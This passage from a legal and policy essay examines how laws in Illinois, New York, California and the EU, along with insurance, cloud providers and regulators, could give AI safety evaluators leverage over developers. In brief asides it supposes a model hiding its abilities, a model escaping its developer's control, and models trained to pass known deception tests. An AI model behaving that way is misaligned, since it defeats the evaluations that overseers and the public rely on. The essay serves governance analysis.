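
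A law could give an annual audit some of the force of an approval by forbidding a developer to release new models until it had a satisfactory report, though Illinois has not done this. A developer without such a report would be in roughly the same position as a listed company that wants to sell new shares but has no clean audit opinion.

### New York and SB 53 require disclosure

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, doesn't require audits. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As in Illinois, the developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. The developer doesn't have to hire an evaluator, so the law leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer and attaches no consequence to an evaluator's refusal.

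The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 went further and would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An evaluator's report could have helped to enforce that general ban. The amendment replaced the whole article before it took effect, and the new text contains no such ban. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

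The New York law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a developer can't escape it just by having its headquarters elsewhere. The law exempts academic research at accredited colleges and a public computing consortium called Empire AI, but these exemptions seem unlikely to matter to the largest developers.

The RAISE Act creates no liability for evaluators, but it preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for a harm. A developer that had relied on an evaluator's favourable report might therefore try to shift part of the blame to the evaluator. Whether it succeeded would depend on other law, such as negligence law.

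Both states modelled their laws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 29, 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows SB 53's definitions, thresholds and structure, and its most notable addition is the compulsory audit. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of outside evaluators, but not to use any. In all three states, a company with revenue of $500 million or less is exempt from the duties that apply only to large developers, however dangerous its model is.

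These disclosure duties should make it easier to tell whether a developer skipped outside testing when its system card names no outside evaluator. A developer covered by the state laws now has to address whether it used one, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for a materially false or misleading statement. An evaluator's refusal could therefore become more visible, but it would still not delay the model's release.

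### California's voluntary certificates

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two more laws about evaluators. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, states that the law does not require a developer to hire one of them or be audited before releasing a model.

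The state will designate the evaluators, but a developer that wants one can choose among them and pay it market rates. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designation. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is not controlled by the company it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending or removing evaluators that misrepresent their findings, fail to follow proper standards or have serious conflicts of interest. These rules could make it harder for a developer to find a lenient designated evaluator, if the agency has enough staff to notice leniency.

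The law gives a developer a modest reason to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the new framework is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause refers only to whether the audit took place, but a court would presumably also want to know what the auditor found, and a bad report could hurt the developer.

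An earlier draft offered much more. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified by a designated organisation at the time of the injury. To rebut the presumption, the victim would have had to produce evidence of carelessness. The organisations would also have had to withdraw certification from models that no longer met their requirements.

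Invented figures can illustrate the value of such a legal advantage. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of leading to a $5 billion claim, and the developer would have a 60% chance of losing in court without an audit. The developer's expected cost without an audit is $60 million (0.02 × 0.6 × $5 billion). Suppose also that the presumption in the draft would cut the chance of losing to 30%, while merely having an audit to show the court would cut it to 55%. The last row of the table uses the $300 million profit from the earlier example.

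| What the evaluator's approval gives the developer | Value of approval |
|---|---|
| Evidence of care in a lawsuit | $5M |
| A presumption of reasonable care | $30M |
| Permission to release the model | $300M |

A developer that needed the evaluator only for evidence would not accept a delay that cost more than $5 million. The presumption would raise that limit to $30 million, but a developer facing a $400 million delay would still ignore a refusal. The evidence and the presumption would both be worth less to a developer that could not pay a judgment in full.

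Dropping the presumption also helped victims. The presumption would have made it harder for them to sue a developer whose dangerous model had been certified by a lenient evaluator. The prospect of a $30 million benefit would also have given developers a stronger reason to look for such an evaluator. Organisations that can grant this kind of legal advantage need strict supervision.

Another abandoned draft would have set a clearer benchmark. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version in which a new state commission would publish two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a stricter one based on emerging best practice. The final law instead asks the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards. A court might eventually use those standards to judge whether an evaluator was careless, but the law itself does not create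 liability for failing to meet them.

### A register of auditors

California's other new law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or perform a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The definition, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that checked whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably need to register. Measuring a model's time horizon, as METR does, probably would not count, because it tests what the model can do and not whether a company has complied with a law.

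AB 1405 does not require developers to commission audits. Its main effect will be on which auditors they can use when they want one or when another law demands it. The rules address several of the ways in which an auditor can become dependent on its client:

- An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though ordinary payment for the audit is allowed.
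- It may not audit a system that it helped to design or operate.
- It may not assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the developer during the previous 12 months.
- Staff may not negotiate for or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, a member of the audit team could accept such a job the day after finishing the audit.

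AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in its access. If the same rule applied to safety evaluations and the reports were published, readers who saw SecureBio's name in a system card could also learn that it had only four days. But AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the client, and the client does not have to publish it.

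To register, auditors submit information about their methods and qualifications. Registration does not prove competence, and the state must say publicly that it does not endorse them. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Losing the right to do this work could be a serious penalty for a specialist firm. It is also easier to enforce than damages against an evaluator with few assets, since the state does not need to collect money. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own professional rules, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. These provisions may help large accounting firms enter the market.

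### Who certifies high-risk systems in the EU?

The EU AI Act gives some evaluators the power to keep "high-risk" AI systems off the market. These are, broadly, systems used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, school admissions and policing, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

For most of the sensitive uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance without an outside body. But suppliers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use a notified body unless they fully apply official technical standards. Products in the second group go through the assessment that existing product law requires, which often also involves a notified body.

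Where the law requires a certificate from a notified body, the supplier can't lawfully sell the system in the EU without one. The supplier chooses the notified body, as PIP did, but the AI Act makes it harder to hide a refusal. A supplier that applies under the Act's own procedure must declare that it has not made the same application to another body. Notified bodies must also tell one another about certificates they refuse or withdraw. A supplier that is refused can still apply to another body, but that body should know about the refusal.

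The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government assumes the liability. It sets no rule for when a notified body must compensate people harmed by a system it certified, so national courts could disagree, as they did over the implants.

A supplier can avoid these duties if it decides that its system does not pose a significant risk even though it falls under one of the listed uses, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It has to document that decision, and it can't use this exception if the system profiles people. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed the duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

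Notified bodies can do little to control the dangers that METR and Apollo study. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it could help someone make a pathogen. The EU deals with that danger through separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not require a certificate.

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act lets the developer do the evaluation itself, and its preamble mentions outside testing as an option.

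The Code of Practice asks for more. It is a voluntary document, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Signatories of the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, and to give those evaluators adequate access and time. There are two exceptions:

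- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a suitable assessment.
- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one.

Each exception depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. The developer initially decides whether its new model is as safe as an earlier one, although finding that out may be the main reason for an outside test. If it relies on an exception, it must justify doing so in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning.

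If one evaluator declines to test a model, a signatory has to look for another, which delays it. But if every qualified evaluator declines, the signatory may qualify for the exception for failed searches. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account, but it can still conclude that the risk is acceptable. In Kraakman's theory, by contrast, refusal by every gatekeeper should stop the wrongdoer completely. Strict liability could make the exception easier to use if it led evaluators to turn down the most dangerous models.

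The developer chooses the evaluators and also decides what to do with their results. Signatories promise not to proceed if a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves. An evaluator's warning therefore puts pressure on the developer but does not bind it. The warning's effect depends largely on whether the Commission acts on it.

### The Commission holds the veto

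Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

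The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if there are signs of systemic risk. The developer has to provide access, which may include source code, and can be fined for refusing. A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

An evaluator working for the Commission would be in a much stronger position than one working for a developer, because the developer could not choose it, dismiss it or give it only four days to evaluate a model. But the evaluator would advise the Commission, which would decide whether to restrict the model. If the evaluator were liable, it could have to pay for the Commission's decision, just as Transluce could have to pay for a decision by OpenAI's safety committee.

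The Commission can intervene, but developers don't need its approval to release a model in the EU, so delay benefits them. Before it acts, the Commission may need to request documents, discuss them with the developer and arrange an evaluation. It can then have the model withdrawn from European users if the developer runs it on its own servers, but if the developer has published the weights, copies will remain in circulation.

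The Act's reach is limited too. A developer could keep a model out of the EU, though it would lose a large market, and people could still use the model elsewhere to cause harm that reaches Europe. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would largely not cover a prototype meant only for internal experiments. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to restrict a major developer's model.

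The table compares the laws by the features that determine an evaluator's leverage.

| Law | Must the developer use an outside evaluator? | Who chooses it? | Does a bad finding stop release or use? | Main ways to avoid the duty | Evaluator's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for an annual company audit from 2028 | The developer | No | Stay below the size thresholds, or follow equivalent federal rules | No special liability |
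| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No, but it must disclose its use of one | The developer | No | No duty to avoid | No special liability |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, from a list of designated organisations | No | No duty to avoid | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | The developer, from registered auditors | No | Commission work that is not a covered audit | Removal from the register |
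| EU rules for high-risk systems | For some biometric systems and regulated products | The supplier | Yes, where a certificate is compulsory | Self-assessment for most listed uses | National law, with compulsory insurance |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Not under the Act; signatories of the Code agree to, with exceptions | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Only if the Commission acts | Use an exception, or keep the model off the EU market | No special liability |

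### Could federal law remove the state duties?

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

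The order did not stop the states from legislating. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, with sponsors from both parties. McNerney presented SB 813 as a response to a federal government "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state Act, but only if the state's emergency management agency has designated it as equivalent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary. New York's law lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's only for reporting safety incidents.

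The Illinois condition prevents a developer from using weak federal rules to avoid an audit, but only while the state law remains in force. Congress could override that law before any auditor has published a report, because Illinois developers will not need their first audits until 2028.

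## If evaluators cannot block release, can liability work another way?

Lawmakers who want evaluators to prevent dangerous releases could give them the power to block releases. Lawmakers could instead require evaluators to report dangers to a regulator, or move the liability to companies that developers depend on more. Some scholars would rely less on liability and more on transparency or direct regulation. Making evaluators liable for careless reports may also be justified, even if it never stops a release.

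### A binding hold

A law could forbid developers from releasing a model, or using it widely internally, until an evaluator agreed. To stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator, a public body would assign one that the developer could not replace, and developers would have to disclose every evaluator they had worked with and what each one concluded. Liability would then work much as Kraakman intended, because a more careful evaluator would stop more of the dangerous models.

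It would probably stop more safe models too. Suppose evaluators review 100 models, two of which are dangerous. As in the earlier examples, releasing a dangerous model has an expected cost of $10 billion, and holding a model back for two months costs $400 million.

| How evaluators behave | Dangerous models stopped | Harm avoided | Safe models held | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
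| Catch 80% of dangerous models, wrongly hold 10% of safe ones | 1.6 | $16B | 9.8 | $3.9B | $12.1B |
| Catch 90% of dangerous models, wrongly hold 50% of safe ones | 1.8 | $18B | 49 | $19.6B | −$1.6B |

An evaluator that fears damages has a reason to behave as in the second row. The evaluator pays if it wrongly approves a dangerous model, but the developer bears the loss if the evaluator wrongly holds back a safe one. Langenbucher similarly worries that risk-averse AI gatekeepers will recommend more than the law requires. Either a negligence rule or a quick appeal to a court would reduce this bias.

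A hold also delays the models that evaluators approve. If an evaluation takes 20 business days, as AEF-1 suggests it often should, the wait costs a little under $200 million at the same rate. Evaluators could avoid much of this delay by starting while the developer is still training the model.

Partnoy points out that when the law makes an approval necessary, clients will pay for it even if it provides no useful information. He calls the resulting privilege a "regulatory license" and argues that it lets gatekeepers do poor work without losing much business. His best-known example is bond-rating agencies. Several laws relied on their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, so bond issuers needed ratings even if the ratings were poor.

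Public assignment would stop evaluators from winning business by being lenient, but it would also guarantee them work. The public body would therefore have to check what they did, perhaps by repeating some of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

A binding hold could even remove the evaluator's liability. When TÜV inspects cars in Germany, it exercises a power delegated by the state. Langenbucher explains that claims over those inspections are brought against the state, and that state liability is rarely available in practice. A law that gave evaluators a similar public power would need to specify who pays for their mistakes.

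### A duty to report

A less drastic law could require evaluators to tell a regulator about dangers and leave the regulator to act. *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (Gadinis and Mangels, 2016) proposes a similar duty for financial gatekeepers, drawing on rules against money laundering. Lawyers, bankers and accountants would have to report any client they suspected of wrongdoing, but would not have to do anything else to stop it. Existing liability rules would stay in place, but a gatekeeper that reported its suspicions and continued to act in good faith would be immune from later claims arising from what it had reported.

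Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), sees several advantages in this duty. Because suspicion is enough to trigger it, gatekeepers have less reason to avoid looking closely. They also have to act early, before their loyalty to the client grows. And a regulator that hears from several gatekeepers can combine what they know. The last advantage could matter for AI, since Apollo, METR and Transluce each examine a different part of OpenAI's work.

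Tuch's main reservation is about the immunity. Suppose an underwriter reports its suspicions about a company whose shares it is selling. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the underwriter must still investigate thoroughly to protect itself from lawsuits. Its report might even make its position worse by showing that it had noticed warning signs. But if courts read the immunity broadly, the underwriter has less reason to keep investigating after it reports.

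This dilemma is milder for AI evaluators, who face no special liability that an immunity could weaken. Still, a broad immunity would encourage them to report every model they tested, and the regulator might then overlook serious warnings.

Tuch also argues more generally that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives, which he considers very hard to show. He still supports the proposal, and also suggests that gatekeepers working on the same transaction share information with one another. AI evaluators would need permission to do this, because their agreements with developers restrict what they may disclose.

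A reporting duty would make an evaluator more like a whistleblower than a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because the evaluator would not withhold anything the developer needed. The evaluator could fairly be held liable for failing to report, but not for a release that the regulator chose not to stop.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had given members of Congress a draft bill containing such a duty. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

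An evaluator would have to report a risk only if it was foreseeable and imminent, and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that only suspected a model of hiding its abilities might not have to report anything, because it could not say that a disaster was imminent. Gadinis and Mangels' lower threshold would cover that case but lead to more false alarms.

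Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Nothing reported about the draft suggests that the government would assign evaluators, so a developer might be able to choose one that rarely found an imminent risk.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government itself halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft that competes with several other proposals.

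### Could insurers guard the gate?

The gatekeepers could also be companies that developers cannot easily dismiss. *The New Gatekeepers* gives examples from other industries. American regulators require BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms for environmental compliance, and expect Pfizer to make sure its suppliers follow safety guidelines. These companies, like Facebook with its app developers, can enforce their demands by threatening to stop dealing with the other firm.

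Insurers could have similar power over AI developers if the law required insurance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, proposed such a requirement in AI Frontiers in July 2026. Under his plan, the government would set minimum liability cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess developers themselves or hire specialist evaluators to do it. The insurers could make continued cover conditional on safety improvements, and would reassess a developer when it began a major training run or published a model's weights.

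Weil argues mainly that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear any resulting losses. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down.

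Weil's policies would apply to all of a developer's operations, so they could cover dangers that a test before release would miss. An insurer that expected to pay for the damage from an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have reason to inspect the developer's test environments.

#### The size of the policy

An insurer's incentive to prevent a disaster is proportional to what it could lose. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a $1 million audit would reduce that chance to 0.5%. If the insurer's policy pays at most $50 million, the audit would save it an average of $250,000, so it would not commission one. With a $5 billion limit, the audit would save it an average of $25 million.

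The smaller figure is closer to what insurers now offer. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

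Weil accepts that private insurers could not pay for the worst catastrophes. An insurer facing a trillion-dollar claim would go bankrupt, much like the developer, so its premiums would not reflect the full danger. He proposes requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

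Investors could provide some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and receive regular payments in return for the risk of losing it in a disaster. A government could require a developer to have a minimum amount of this cover to get a licence. If investors thought a developer was too dangerous and refused to buy its bonds, it could not get the licence.

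#### Could developers insure themselves?

The largest developers can pay for many losses without an insurer. If the law let them meet an insurance requirement from their own reserves, or through an insurer they owned, no outsider would have money at stake or the power to refuse them coverage. A workable mandate would have to prevent this.

Developers might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests they might do so if the law made them share the cost of one another's disasters, and notes that many large American law firms already insure themselves this way. Each member would have a reason to monitor the others. But they would all benefit from cheap cover and fast releases, so they might agree on lenient standards.

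#### Would insurers reduce the danger?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risk, and draw on the history of cyber insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* partly explains that history by noting that even after the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. AI insurers have the same problem now, so they would probably need a legal right to inspect developers.

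Insurance also probably won't work unless the developer itself is liable, because an insurer pays only when its customer owes something, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*. In October 2026 the Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the Trump administration preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. It also quoted a researcher who said it was still unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to ensure that their models cause no harm.

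### Cloud providers and large customers

Cloud providers rent out the computing power that many developers use to train and run their models. They could stop a developer's internal experiments as well as its public releases, which no evaluator can do. A law could make providers liable if they kept serving a developer after learning of a serious danger.

This would work better on some developers than on others. Google runs its own cloud business, so it would have to police itself. A developer that rents computing power would struggle to replace a large supplier within weeks, but it could spread its work across several suppliers or build its own data centres over a few years.

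Suppliers may also depend on their customers. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If those figures are right, Anthropic can't easily leave its suppliers, but they would also lose a great deal by cutting off its access. They would therefore have a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, as Andersen did with Enron.

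A provider would also have trouble detecting danger. It can see how much computing power a developer uses, but this doesn't reveal whether a model is deceptive. The provider would have to hire evaluators or demand their reports, which would at least give an unfavorable report more weight.

Large customers have less power, because each controls only its own purchases. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, yet Anthropic kept releasing models. Customers would have more influence if many of them insisted on the same evaluation. Making them liable for harm caused by the AI systems they use would give them a reason to insist, but they still could not stop a developer from using a model internally.

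### Transparency and better governance

Langenbucher would rely on disclosure and governance instead of strict liability. Under her plan, AI auditors would publish their general testing methods and standards. For each company they assessed, they would publish only a short certificate or score, to protect its secrets. The public would learn which companies had passed, and developers, lawmakers and rival auditors could study the methods and improve them.

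She acknowledges that when an auditor publishes its methods, competitors get something it may have spent years developing, and that the industry may settle on a poor method too early. Safety evaluators would have another problem, since a developer that knew exactly how an evaluator tested for deception could train a model to pass. Evaluators might have to describe their methods publicly but keep the individual test questions secret.

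She proposes that auditors be accredited and independent of the companies they assess, as notified bodies must be in the EU. Each company would have a committee of directors to deal with its auditor, as listed American companies do. The directors would need to understand both AI and the law, and she admits that independent people with this knowledge may be hard to find.

These reforms would mainly make it harder to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, because accreditation would exclude some weak evaluators and published methods would expose others. They would not let an evaluator withhold anything a developer needs for release, or stop a developer from skipping the evaluation.

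### Direct regulation

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers but thinks lawsuits alone cannot control the dangers of AI. A developer that could be liable for a danger has a reason not to investigate it, or not to disclose what it finds. This is especially worrying because developers have much of the expertise needed to understand these dangers.

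Lawsuits can also make a struggling company more reckless. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may release an even riskier model, because success might save the company and failure would cost it little more.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes to developers' liability that would create demand for evaluators. For example, a developer that harmed someone through its own fault would pay extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent evaluators. After some catastrophes, its directors and senior officers would also be personally liable.

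In an earlier example, a developer faced an expected legal cost of $60 million. If the law tripled damages for developers without an independent evaluator, that cost would rise to $180 million. Hiring an evaluator would then reduce the developer's expected cost by $120 million, far more than the price of most audits, but the developer could still ignore what the evaluator told it.

Ramakrishnan concludes that these changes would not be enough, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the dangers of their models and give independent private firms or government officials the power to enforce this before anyone is harmed. In 2024, he argued that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing.

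Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government itself examine each large developer. Accredited private evaluators might assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences. A developer cannot replace a regulator the way it can replace an evaluator, and the regulator could block a model's release if Congress gave it that power.

In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But those controls are not a law that defines when a model is too dangerous to release.

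Direct regulation needs officials with enough expertise and independence to overrule powerful companies. Weil argues that if the government could reliably create a body of such officials, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers at all. Direct regulation also needs political support. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 2026) described a Senate proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign the proposal.

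### Liability for inaccurate reports

Insurers, customers, company directors and governments increasingly use evaluators' reports to make decisions. That is the best reason to make evaluators liable for negligence now, and it applies even if they cannot block a release. If evaluators had to pay for losses caused by careless errors, they would have more reason to check their facts, and readers could rely on their reports with more confidence.

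Suppose an evaluator says it confirmed that a developer ran a certain biology test on the final version of a model, and an insurer relies on that statement when it sells the developer a policy. If the statement was false and the evaluator never looked at the records, the insurer could sue for its loss. Many American courts already allow similar claims against accountants, but only by the limited group of people the accountants expected to rely on their work. Such a limit would keep the evaluator from owing money to everyone harmed by an AI disaster.

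Liability for accuracy has a different aim from Kraakman's theory. He wanted gatekeepers to prevent wrongdoing, so he asked whether they could stop it. Liability for accuracy depends only on whether the evaluator took reasonable care to make its report true. The table compares the two kinds of liability, assuming a negligence standard for both.

| What the evaluator does | Liable for failing to prevent harm? | Liable for an inaccurate report? |
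|---|---|---|
| Carelessly reports that a dangerous model is safe | Yes, if a correct finding would have stopped the release | Yes, to those who reasonably relied on the report |
| Accurately reports a danger, but the developer releases the model | Only if the evaluator could have stopped it | No |
| Tests carefully but misses a hidden danger | No | No |
| Carelessly reports that a safe model is dangerous | No | Possibly, to the developer |

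Liability for false alarms would discourage evaluators from protecting themselves by condemning every model. But developers could threaten lawsuits to suppress criticism, so the law would need to protect evaluators that had reasonable grounds for an unfavourable finding.

Liability could also make reports less useful. Partnoy notes that law firms spend many hours investigating share offerings but give extremely narrow legal opinions. Evaluators might likewise narrow their conclusions or stop publishing them. A nonprofit such as METR, which earns no fees from its reports, would have especially little reason to accept the risk. A law could reduce this problem by capping damages, protecting evaluators that clearly state what they did not check, and requiring every report to cover certain basic facts.

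Courts would also need experts to judge whether an evaluator had been careful. Ramakrishnan points out that many specialists have worked for AI developers or still have financial ties to them. In such a small field, an expert witness might well be the evaluator's competitor or former colleague. Such conflicts of interest would matter less for narrow factual claims, such as whether an evaluator had checked a certain record, so liability for accuracy could reasonably start with such claims.
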